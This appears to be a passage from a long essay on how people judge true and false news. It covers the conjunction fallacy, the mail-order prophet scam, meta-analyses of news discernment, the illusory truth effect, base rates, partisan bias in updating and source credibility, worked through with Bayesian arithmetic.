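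Students made this error less often when they were asked to count cases instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked them what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. When the question was "how many of the 100 participants" instead, the share fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55. The researchers designed these problems to produce errors, so the rates don't show how often people go wrong in daily life.

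Probability theory corrects the mistake of thinking a story more probable because a detail has been added to it. Experience leaves this mistake in place, and asking whether a story fits what is known can even make it worse, because a well-chosen detail improves the fit. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive and method. The guesses make the case more coherent, so it seems stronger, although each one can only make the whole account less probable. Tversky and Kahneman also quote a character in *The Mikado* who adds details to give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". Later researchers have linked the mistake to belief in conspiracy theories.

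### When detail is evidence

The conjunction rule applies to the chance that every part of a story is true. Readers usually care more about the main claim, and the presence of a detail can be evidence for that claim. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a certain kind of detail is three times as common in true accounts as in invented ones. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that the claim is true.

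Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true. If 60% of the true accounts and 20% of the invented ones include the detail, then 60 true accounts and 180 invented ones include it, so 25% of the 240 accounts with the detail are true. The conjunction rule still holds. If ten of the 60 true accounts get the detail wrong, the claim and the detail are both correct in 50 of the 240 cases, or about 21%, which is less than 25%.

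Detail does not change the probability of a claim if inventors supply it as often as truthful people do, so a claim with a 10% chance of being true stays at 10%. If inventors supply it three times as often, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:27, and the claim has less than a 4% chance of being true. A reader therefore has to ask whether a truthful person would be more likely than an inventor to include the detail.

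The strength of a piece of evidence can change over time, as Casey Newton found with the technical paper in the food-delivery hoax on Reddit. Suppose that such papers used to accompany genuine leaks 50 times as often as fakes, but now do so only twice as often. A paper would once have raised the probability of a claim from 10% to about 85%, but would now raise it to only about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the correct result for each ratio, but a reader needs some familiarity with AI tools to know which ratio to use.

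Details also give a reader more to check. According to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*, the supposed whistleblower's badge had "Uber Eats" on it instead of "Uber". If an inventor gets each checkable detail right 70% of the time, he will get five independent details right only about 17% of the time. If truthful people get all five right 85% of the time, a story that passes all five checks has a likelihood ratio of about 5. That would raise the probability that the story is true from 10% to 36%, but only if someone has checked the details.

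The way someone tells a story counts against it only if people who invent stories tell them that way more often than truthful people do. Platformer reported that the Reddit post came from a new account called Trowaway_whistleblow. A real whistleblower would also want a new account with no link to his name, so this is weak evidence either way. A lack of loose ends may count against a rumour, but hardly against a police report that an officer has had time to edit. Some stories would have reached us differently if they had been true. For example, a person whose chest pains were getting worse would be more likely to call another ambulance than to have a friend consult a chatroom. We can make these judgements by asking the informal question, if we know how real patients, police officers and whistleblowers behave.

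### The mail-order prophet

An unknown investment firm sends a letter predicting that a certain share will rise this month, and it does. Every month another letter predicts a rise or a fall, and after ten months all ten have been right. The firm then offers to sell its next prediction.

The firm had begun with 1,024 addresses. It told half of the recipients that the share would rise and half that it would fall, then wrote again only to the 512 who had received the correct prediction. It halved the list every month until one person was left, who had received ten correct predictions from a firm that knew nothing about shares. *Is Bayesianism susceptible to the mail order prophet scam*, an online discussion, opens with a version that has 64 recipients. The person who posed the puzzle suspected that a Bayesian who had never heard of the trick ought to believe the firm.

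Suppose the last recipient considers only two explanations, a prophet who is always right and a guesser who has been lucky, and initially gives the prophet a 1% chance. A guesser gets ten predictions right one time in 1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 and the posterior odds are 1,024 to 99 in the prophet's favour, a probability of about 91%. A lower prior may only delay the mistake. With a prior of one in a million, ten correct letters raise the probability to only about 0.1%, but twenty would raise it to 51%. One participant in the discussion noted that a firm that wrote to everyone on Earth could guarantee one recipient only about 32 correct predictions.

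Suppose the recipient thinks of the scam and guesses that for every real prophet who writes to 1,024 strangers, a million firms run this scheme on lists of the same size. The firms leave a million people with ten correct letters, one per firm, and the prophet leaves 1,024. Someone with ten correct letters therefore has about a 0.1% chance of having heard from the prophet.

Thinking of the scam changes the prior, because the recipient now sees why many people with no gift for prediction would send such letters. The letters are no less surprising for this recipient, since each person on the list had only one chance in 1,024 of being the last. The request for money also counts against the prophet. As several participants argued, a person who could predict share prices would have better ways to get rich.

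Other tricks would guarantee that a chosen victim received ten correct letters. A swindler might write each letter after the result and forge an earlier postmark. As with the illusion of a man walking across a tank of water, more letters like these could not help the recipient tell the trick from real predictions.

Bayes' rule cannot supply any of these explanations. It divides probability among the explanations a person has listed, and if the true one is missing, the others get its share. The recipient who reached 91% made no arithmetic mistake. Participants in the discussion replied that an ideal Bayesian would have listed every possible explanation from the start, and that real people can add new ones and revise their priors. The person who posed the puzzle answered that the new ideas must then come from somewhere other than Bayes' rule, and gave the example of Mercury, whose orbit didn't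 fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1901 astronomers had good reason to suspect an unseen planet, because they had discovered Neptune by assuming that one was disturbing another planet's orbit. The correct explanation was general relativity, which nobody had yet thought of.

The objection is sound, but a reader can still include "some trick I haven't thought of" in the list. A person who has never heard of the halving scheme can still judge that an unknown trick is more likely than an oracle. One participant tells everyone who asks about a dodgy message that "it's always a scam", and that they can work out later how it operates. Another recommended asking what process had produced the letters. A participant who was asked whether explicit probabilities were necessary said no. In this case, readers can reject the story mostly because they are familiar with dishonest mail, and the calculation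 becomes useful only after someone has thought of a trick.

However, an unspecified trick can explain away any evidence, a fault Yudkowsky found in his own reasoning about the ambulance. One participant compared the letters to texts from someone claiming to be Donald Trump and announcing the next tariff, and thought even six correct announcements should not convince anyone. Jeffrey Goldberg was in a similar position when the Signal chat appeared on his phone, but that chat was real. The halving scheme works because a share can only rise or fall, but a secret attack has too many possible times and targets for anyone to have covered them all with different messages.

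Another participant had received a notice that a package was waiting at a nearby gas station. It was a new television, which the participant had not ordered and thought was part of a scam. Someone at the support number on the box explained that a local bank was giving televisions to people who opened accounts, as the participant had done a few weeks before. The participant plugged the television in only after calling the bank, which confirmed the story. A swindler could have put a false number on the box, but getting the bank to confirm the story would have been much harder.

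## How well people judge true and false news without training

Few people who read a strange headline have studied probability theory, and even fewer have the numbers to apply it. If most of them believed whatever they read, there would be a strong case for teaching them Bayes' rule. Psychologists have tested whether people do this in many similar experiments, which show them a mix of true and false headlines, often formatted like Facebook posts, and ask how accurate each one is.

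*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 67 articles of this kind. It covers 303 results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who rated 2,167 news items between them. It uses only neutral conditions, in which the experimenters had not tried to improve anyone's judgement. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and more than half in Europe, but only 2% in Africa.

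### Discernment and the lean towards disbelief

Pfänder and Altay measured discernment by subtracting the average accuracy rating of false news from that of true news. Two groups can have the same discernment even if one mainly errs by doubting true news and the other by believing false news. Suppose people in one study call 50% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones accurate, while people in another call 80% of the true headlines and 50% of the false ones accurate. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both studies.

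The second measure, called skepticism bias, is a form of response bias. It is the error on true news minus the error on false news, so a positive figure means people doubt true news more than they believe false news. In the first study, people misjudge 50% of the true items and 20% of the false ones, so the bias is plus 30 points. In the second, it is minus 30 points.

On average, participants distinguished true news from false news well. They rated true news 1.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) higher than false news. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen true headline would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. True news received the higher average rating in 298 of the 303 results.

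The tendency to disbelieve was much smaller (d = 0.32) and less consistent, appearing in 203 of the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. People were therefore far from certain about either, and their ratings were slightly less accurate for true news.

Most of the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings Pfänder and Altay had could tell true news from false to some degree, though some were much better at it than others. About 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 12% did the reverse, so these averages were not due to just a few excellent judges.

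The researchers also compared headlines that suited participants' politics with those that did not. People were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases, but they rated unwelcome headlines as less accurate whether or not they were true. The lean towards disbelief was 0.58 for unwelcome news and −0.20 for welcome news, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. This suggests that partisans misjudge news mainly by doubting true reports that favour the other side.

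Hardly any of these participants can have calculated a posterior probability for each headline, so people don't need explicit Bayesian reasoning to tell true news from false with some success. The results don't show how much better people could do or what they relied on.

### What readers go by

People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies face to face, because most of the signs they look for have little to do with lying. Readers of news also seem to rely on superficial signs. They form quick impressions from the source, the typeface, the quality of the pictures, the number of advertisements and the tone of the writing, and many say they go by intuition.

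Pfänder and Altay suggest that some of these signs are more reliable for news than the usual signs of lying are. People's trust in news outlets corresponds closely to fact-checkers' ratings of them in the United States and Europe. False news also tends to be more politically slanted, surprising, disgusting, funny and sensational than true news, and more interesting if true. People who invent news usually want attention, and stories designed to attract it often look different from ordinary reports. Someone lying in conversation may only want to be believed, and can achieve this by behaving like everyone else.

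A sensational tone is less common in true news than in false news (a likelihood ratio below 1), so readers can benefit from treating it as a sign of falsehood even if they don't know the exact ratio. But this can also lead them to doubt true reports of extraordinary events, such as the leaked Signal chat, and it stops being useful if forgers learn to write dull stories.

Discernment was no better in studies that displayed the source's name than in studies that left it out. The comparison is weak because it is between different studies with different headlines, but it suggests that participants could often judge from the content alone. It also suggests that a publisher's name does not help much unless the reader knows something about the publisher or looks it up.

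### Mercier's account of vigilant listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people judge information fairly well because they evolved to do so. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he begins with an argument he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, that communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If most messages harmed listeners, listeners would evolve to ignore them, just as cave animals can lose their sight.

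Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything, and Mercier argues that they can do so because they check it. He calls this combination "open vigilance". He does not think that humans began as gullible and gradually became more suspicious. Chimpanzees, by comparison, generally ignore someone who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust one another. People first ask whether a claim is plausible, and if it is, they decide mainly by the source. They also change their minds when they hear a good argument, even on puzzles where they were sure of a wrong answer. These habits are much the same as the ordinary critical habits, except that Mercier thinks people have them without being taught.

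Mercier argues that the absurd beliefs many people hold are often "reflective", meaning that people profess them without letting them guide their actions as ordinary beliefs do. Some flat-earthers, for example, may enjoy belonging to a group, or doing their own research when nobody asks for their opinion on anything else. Mercier also thinks that people mostly use false stories about vaccines to justify an existing unease about injecting a healthy baby with something related to a disease. A small minority has firmly opposed vaccination in every society, but their reasons have varied, including fears of autism, infertility and turning into a cow.

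The meta-analysis fits this account, since its participants could tell true from false and were more inclined to doubt than to believe. But the evolutionary argument requires only that listening benefits the listener on average, so people could still be easy to fool in particular ways. The idea of reflective beliefs also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call almost any foolish belief reflective unless someone has measured how the believer acts.

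Stronger evidence against Mercier comes from experiments in which people's beliefs depend on things unrelated to the truth. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then showed them 20 headlines, half of them false. For nearly every emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, people who felt it more strongly found the false headlines more believable, but not the true ones.

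Emotional people might be more credulous for some other reason, so four more experiments, with 3,884 participants, encouraged some people to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. Those encouraged to rely on emotion believed false headlines more than the reason group and a control group did, but believed true headlines about as much. Even the most emotional participants in the first study could tell true from false on average, so emotion seems to weaken people's vigilance without removing it. These results give some support to slowing down when a story provokes outrage.

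### Whether pausing to think helps

Slowing down might not help people judge news. According to one theory, people use reasoning to defend their existing political beliefs, so more thought should make them more partisan. A more traditional view is that more thought corrects hasty mistakes.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested the two views by asking each participant to judge 16 political headlines twice. Half the headlines were false. For each one, participants first had seven seconds to decide whether it was accurate, while also memorising a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could think as long as they liked. After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The change was the same whether or not a headline suited their politics, which supports the traditional view.

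Another group answered only once, without a time limit. Compared with this group, people giving hurried first answers were more likely to believe false headlines, whichever political side the headlines favoured, and less likely to believe true headlines that went against their own politics.

Having more time to think improves people's judgment of headlines modestly. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, paid 760 Americans a small bonus for each headline they judged correctly. Those with unlimited time judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for those given six seconds, a difference of about one headline in the 32 that each person saw. The time limit made people less accurate on both true and false headlines but did not change their tendency towards disbelief.

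Each of the two experiments took place in a single sitting, with headlines the researchers had chosen in advance. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) instead sent live headlines to the phones of 110 people, three times a day for two weeks. Some headlines were genuine or paraphrased, and in others an OpenAI model had inserted a falsehood. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated true items 3.61 on average and false items 2.63. When they had only seven seconds to read an item, but unlimited time to judge it, they rated false items about 0.2 points higher and true items about the same.

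The overall gap between true and false items in this study is about 0.86 standard deviations. That is smaller than the average in the meta-analysis but still large, even though the false items started as real headlines and fact-checkers did not choose them. People can therefore detect some false news that does not come from a hoaxer looking for attention.

These studies support slowing down, but they do not show how people use the extra time. Bago and colleagues note that the mental steps are still poorly specified. A person who thinks again about a headline might remember a relevant fact, notice that a detail makes no sense, or ask how often such things happen. Only the last resembles informal Bayesian reasoning, and none of the three experiments separated it from the others.

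### How repetition raises belief

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are, then later judge the truth of a longer list that includes those statements. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people treat this ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from having read the words before. As the title suggests, the effect occurs even when the claim contradicts a person's general views.

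Other experiments have measured how far the effect extends:

- Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later, and found it every time.
- Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief went on rising with the number of repetitions.
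- Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, matched conspiracy theories with equally plausible pieces of false trivia. On a six-point scale, one earlier reading raised belief in the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 and in the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95.

Researchers at first thought that repetition did not make absurd claims more believable. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that it made false headlines more believable but had no effect on statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, suspected that earlier rating scales had been too coarse to detect a small change. They showed 232 people absurd statements five times each, including the claim that elephants run faster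 than cheetahs, and had them rate statements from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true).

The average rating was −43.6 for new statements and −41.2 for repeated ones, so repetition made the absurd claims seem slightly less false but nowhere near true. Only 53% of the participants showed the effect, while 28% found the repeated statements less believable than the new ones.

Repetition also has a fairly small effect on belief in news. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations overall, but by only 0.17 for headlines. The difference Pfänder and Altay found between true and false headlines is more than six times as large as this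 effect for headlines. Repetition can sway an unsure reader, but it would rarely make them believe a headline that seems plainly false.

It is still a mistake to believe a sentence more because it has been repeated, since a second showing is equally likely whether the sentence is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). A reader who checks who else reports a story may make this mistake without noticing, because a widely copied story feels as though many people have confirmed it.

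Readers can protect themselves from the effect of repetition for a while without using probabilities. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found that repetition had less effect on people who had considered whether a headline was true when they first saw it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.10 when people judged the truth of statements at first sight and 0.47 when they only read them. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. The protection seems to wear off after about two days.

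### Why real news may be harder

In most of these experiments, the false headlines came from fact-checking websites. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are clearly false, and some participants may already have heard that a story had been debunked. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that people's apparent skill may partly result from fact-checkers' past work.

Three of the studies in their meta-analysis avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Participants rated the headlines soon afterwards, and so did either fact-checkers or the researchers. Among the 10,170 participants, all in the United States, discernment was below average and people leaned towards belief. Three studies from one country cannot overturn the general result, but they suggest that the lean towards disbelief depends on which false stories researchers choose. They are also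 hard to reconcile with Mercier's claim that people are vigilant listeners, who should be able to judge both fresh news and old hoaxes.

People also do worse on some subjects than on others. In spring 2022, a survey asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to judge ten claims about the war in Ukraine. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, calculated that the average respondent had about a 61.5% chance of rating a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, compared with 50% from guessing. Respondents leaned towards disbelief, mostly when the claims favoured Russia. Few of them can have known much about events at the front, so checking the claims against what they already knew would not have helped most of them much.

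The experiments also told people to judge accuracy. Someone scrolling through a feed may never consider whether a post is true, and the studies of repetition suggest that being asked makes a difference. But people outside the laboratory can avoid outlets they distrust and look up stories that seem odd, so the experiments might overstate or understate how well people judge news in daily life.

### When false items are rare

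About half of the items in a typical experiment are false. Most people's news contains far fewer falsehoods, so the same level of skill gives different results outside the experiment. If a reader accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, then in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false items, 70% of the items she rejects are false.

Now suppose she judges 10,000 items in a feed where 5% are false. Of the 9,500 true items, she rejects 30%, or 2,850. Of the 500 false items, she rejects 70%, or 350. About 89% of the 3,200 items she rejects are therefore true. Her ability has not changed, but true items are now so common that the ones she wrongly rejects outnumber the false ones she catches.

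The real share of false news may be lower than 5%. Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news makes up less than 0.5% of what Americans see in the media each day, although some groups see much more. At 0.5%, about 99% of the news this reader rejects would be true.

| Share of items that are false | True items rejected, per 10,000 | False items rejected, per 10,000 | Share of rejected items that are true | Share of accepted items that are false |
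|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 2,985 | 35 | 99% | 0.2% |

These figures hold only if she keeps rejecting items at the same rate, although readers may become more accepting when false items are rare. In the 5% feed, she would be right more often if she believed everything, 95% of the time instead of 70%, but she would also believe all 500 false items instead of 150. Whether she would be better off depends on how much harm a false belief does compared with a missed fact. For example, believing in a fake cure could do more harm than doubting dozens of true reports about celebrities.

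In the feed where 5% of items are false, true items outnumber false ones 19 to 1, but a reader is only about 2.3 times as likely to sense that something is wrong with a false item as with a true one. A warning sign makes an item more likely false than true only if it is more than 19 times as likely to appear with a false item as with a true one. A sensational headline is unlikely to meet that standard, but a search that finds no trace of a supposedly major event might.

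Thinking about base rates can keep a reader from rejecting too many true stories. She can ask who published a story and whether it fits what is known without considering how much of her feed is false, and so may reject far too much of it. She does not need an exact figure to correct this. She only needs to know that most of what she sees is true, and to look for stronger evidence than a feeling that a story seems wrong before rejecting it.

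## Whether people's untrained judgements already follow Bayes' rule

A well-known puzzle suggests that people ignore base rates even when they are given the figures, so readers who don't know Bayes' rule may also fail to allow for the share of false stories in their feed. In the taxi-cab problem, a cab hits someone at night and drives away. Of the city's cabs, 85% are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and she identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was green?

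Many people answer 80%, which repeats the witness's accuracy and ignores how rare green cabs are. If the witness sees 100 of the city's cabs, she correctly identifies 12 of the 15 green ones but also mistakes 17 of the 85 blue ones for green. Only 12 of the 29 cabs she calls green are green, or about 41%. In odds form, the prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85.

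People may not make the same mistake with news. Bordalo et al. note in *How People Use Statistics* that people given all the numbers overreact to the evidence in some problems and underreact in others, and that their errors change between versions of the same problem. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel cite a 1996 review by Koehler, which found that people generally pay more attention to the base rate if they answer several versions of a problem in which it varies. Someone who sees the share of green cabs change from one question to the next is more likely to realise that it matters.

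Psychologists once had a higher opinion of people's intuitions. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, describe a 1967 review that drew on more than 160 experiments and compared the mind to an intuitive statistician. Psychologists' view changed dramatically within seven years. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that the field's experimental methods helped shape what researchers believed about human rationality.

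### Base rates learned from experience

The taxi-cab problem gives the base rate as a percentage. News readers are rarely told what share of the stories in their feed is false, so they have to learn it by reading. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a large survey experiment, and a replication with incentives, that tested whether people do this. Some participants saw a feed of mostly true headlines, and others saw one of mostly false headlines. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, describes an experiment of this design that randomly assigned participants to the feeds.

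Someone who follows Bayes' rule should judge the same headline differently depending on how much of the feed is true. Suppose a headline has a suspicious feature that is three times as common among false headlines as among true ones. If 80% of the feed is true, the feature lowers the odds that the headline is true from 4:1 to 4:3, so the reader should still lean towards believing it. If only 20% of the feed is true, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:12, and the reader should reject it.

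The participants behaved in this way, making more errors on whichever type of headline was rarer in their feed and fewer on the common type. After seeing many true headlines, for example, they were more likely to believe a false one.

Their errors on the rarer type of headline were also faster. A person who already leans towards "true" needs little persuasion to give that answer, so her mistakes about false headlines should be quick. The researchers fitted a computational model of how people deliberate and attributed the differences between the feeds to people's first intuitions, which worked like prior probabilities. These intuitions showed "some persistence", and Orchinik found that they carried over to new environments. Someone used to reliable news may therefore be too trusting at first on a site full of hoaxes, and someone who has just left such a site may doubt honest reporting.

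These experiments are better evidence about news than the taxi-cab problem, because participants learned the base rate from headlines, as readers do. Participants adjusted their judgements in the right direction, but a cruder habit, such as drifting towards the answer they had given most often, would produce a similar pattern. To show that people follow Bayes' rule closely, researchers would also have to find that they adjust by the right amount.

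A tendency to believe what one reads is therefore not necessarily a defect. According to *Judging Truth*, calling claims true more often than false generally makes people more accurate. Orchinik notes that the news most Americans consume is overwhelmingly true, and suggests that learning this can lead them to believe the occasional false story. Reading false stories can make people warier. In an experiment by Lee et al. with 499 people, those who read a series of false health and science claims were more likely to call later claims false, and their judgements were more accurate.

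Even people's tendency to believe repeated statements more may have a rational basis. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue that repetition can be evidence when a source is credible but sometimes makes errors. Suppose that each time such a source speaks, it is twice as likely to make a particular true statement as a particular false one. Hearing the statement once then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and hearing it twice has a ratio of 4. With a source that usually lies, repetition should make the statement less believable.

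In one experiment, 4,966 people saw 16 headlines, some of them repeatedly. One group's headlines included 12 true ones, and the other's included only four. Repetition raised belief by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was about 1.5 points smaller in the group that saw mostly false headlines. In a second experiment, 2,484 people read statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and the effect of repetition again depended on how much they trusted the speaker. People seem to treat repetition as weak evidence and to discount it when the source is unreliable. This is sensible only if the source decides anew each time what to say. An experimenter who repeats a headline regardless of its truth gives people no further reason to believe it.

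### Trust in welcome news

People's political loyalties also affect what they believe, but it is hard to show that this violates Bayes' rule. A Democrat and a Republican with different priors should react differently to the same report. The partisan doubts that Pfänder and Altay found in their meta-analysis could therefore result from correct updating on different priors.

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. In one question, he told participants that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. Participants guessed a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which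 was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and estimated the chance that it was True News. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

The message should not have changed anyone's trust in the source. Suppose a participant guesses 60:

1. By his own account, there is a 50% chance that the true figure is above 60 and a 50% chance that it is below.
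2. True News says "greater" if the figure is above 60, so he should expect True News to say this 50% of the time.
3. Fake News says "greater" if the figure is below 60, so he should expect Fake News to say it 50% of the time too.
4. The likelihood ratio is 1. If he thought beforehand that the source was equally likely to be True News or Fake News, he should still think so afterwards.

The same argument applies if the message says "less". It also applies whatever his politics are, because his guess already reflects them. Someone who believes that crime soared under Obama might guess 80 instead, but would then have to think 80 equally likely to be too high or too low.

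Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analysed the answers of the 987 people who passed his checks for attention and understanding. On nine political topics, including gun laws, climate change and racial discrimination, participants thought that a message favouring their own party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one favouring the other party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among strong partisans. Participants trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than those favouring their own party but more than those favouring the other. A second experiment a year later confirmed the results.

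The bias is moderate. Participants gave messages an average 57% chance of being true, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. They responded as if a welcome message were evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, that its source was honest. This would make little difference to someone who knew the source's record, but a reader who did it with story after story could form beliefs far from what the evidence supports.

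The bias also led people to trust false messages more than true ones. Their guesses on political topics tended to be wrong in their own party's favour, so Fake News messages said the answer lay even further in the direction they liked, while True News messages said it lay in the other direction. Participants rated messages from Fake News 6 points more likely to be true than those from True News on these topics, but not on the neutral questions.

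Base-rate neglect cannot explain the gap, because a person who ignored the prior would still have no reason to trust one message more than the other. The main doubt is whether people's first guesses were honest midpoints. If the second screen made them think again and move towards their party's view, a welcome message would seem more likely to be true. But Thaler found no sign that they spent longer on either kind of message, taking about 15 seconds on each. Participants who were free to change their guesses were also more likely to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one, which suggests that they believed it and were not just showing support for their party.

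The experiment is good evidence that people's untrained judgements about politics depart from Bayes' rule. The participants also did not correct themselves over the rounds, but they learned the right answers only at the end.

### When an implausible claim discredits its source

What a source says often changes how much we trust it, and Bayes' rule can require us to update both that trust and our belief about the claim at once. If a stranger tells us that the Earth is flat, we become slightly less sure that it is round, at least in theory, and much less likely to believe the stranger about anything else.

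In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and its source has a 50% chance of being reliable. Out of 1,000 such cases, the source is reliable in 500 and asserts the claim in the 50 where it is true. In the other 500, the source asserts the claim at random in 250, and the claim is true in 25 of these. The source therefore asserts the claim in 300 cases. The claim is true in 75 of them, and the source is reliable in 50. After hearing the claim, the reader should therefore raise its probability from 10% to 25% and lower the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to about 17%.

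Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people use the source to judge a claim and the claim to judge the source. In one example, a man recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Some participants were told he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Reliable sources raised the rating by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.7.

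The fall is surprising, because a source that tosses a coin should have no effect. A different model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth, so that their support for a claim counts against it. A buyer might treat a used-car dealer's advice this way. The participants seem to have viewed some of the unreliable sources this way too, though they knew only a line or two about them.

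To test the other direction, the researchers asked 131 people to rate the source before and after reading the claim. An expected claim raised the source's rating by about 0.5 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.1. When they repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online labour market, expected claims again raised the source's rating, but the drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change.

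A final experiment avoided mentioning reliability. Some of the 416 participants read that Michael had told someone how to treat a cough, and then that he had recommended a new medicine for preventing heart attacks. Others read only the second claim. Participants who first read an unexpected claim from him found his second claim about 0.6 points less convincing than those who first read an expected one. People therefore seem to judge a source by what it says, even when nobody asks them to. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the changes than for their size, since nobody compared the ratings with exact probabilities.

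It is reasonable to trust a source less because of a claim it makes if we have good independent grounds for thinking the claim improbable. This can even be safer than relying on credentials. *Whom to trust?* points out that a label such as "expert" can be as misleading as the message itself, and that the most straightforward way to judge a source is to assess whether what it says is correct. A page that reports an airliner in a cave gives readers good reason to doubt its other stories.

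The same reasoning entrenches error when the reader's prior is wrong. Suppose the claim in the example, which she thought 10% likely, was true. She has then cut her trust in an honest source from 50% to 17%. If the source makes a second claim, on a different subject about which she has no opinion, she will give it a 58% chance of being true, instead of the 75% she would have given it at her original level of trust. If she keeps meeting true reports that she finds implausible, she may end up trusting only sources that share her mistakes.

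Collins and colleagues think this process could contribute to political polarization, because people can find an opponent's claims implausible more often than they can prove them false. The process is faster if people also treat the other side as reliably wrong and take an opponent's statement as evidence for the opposite view. In computer simulations, groups that update in the way Olsson and Angere describe typically split into opposing camps.

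A reader can limit the damage by judging sources on claims she can check independently. This gives her evidence of their accuracy, so she does not have to infer it from how well they agree with her.

### How correct updating can preserve a false belief

A false belief can also last when a person trusts the evidence and uses it correctly. In *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, Brody (2022) models a person who always follows Bayes' rule and has to choose between two options. The person receives a steady stream of information about which is right, made up of a true signal and random noise, such as rumours and honest mistakes.

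In Brody's simulations, people who began 99% sure of the wrong option had hardly changed their minds after two years, though the evidence pointed the other way. The views of people who began 80% sure varied much more. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which everyone multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. At the rate of information Brody uses, two years of evidence typically has a ratio of about 2.7 in favour of the truth, which makes little difference to someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 on the truth.

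| Initial belief in the wrong option | Typical belief after two years | Time until a typical person is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 2.8 years |
| 99% | 97% | 9.2 years |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 18.4 years |

Brody calls such people tenacious Bayesians. Unlike the partisans in Thaler's experiment, they do not favour evidence that suits them, and their only error is in the prior. An observer who saw only that they had read two years of contrary evidence without changing their minds might wrongly conclude that they were ignoring it.

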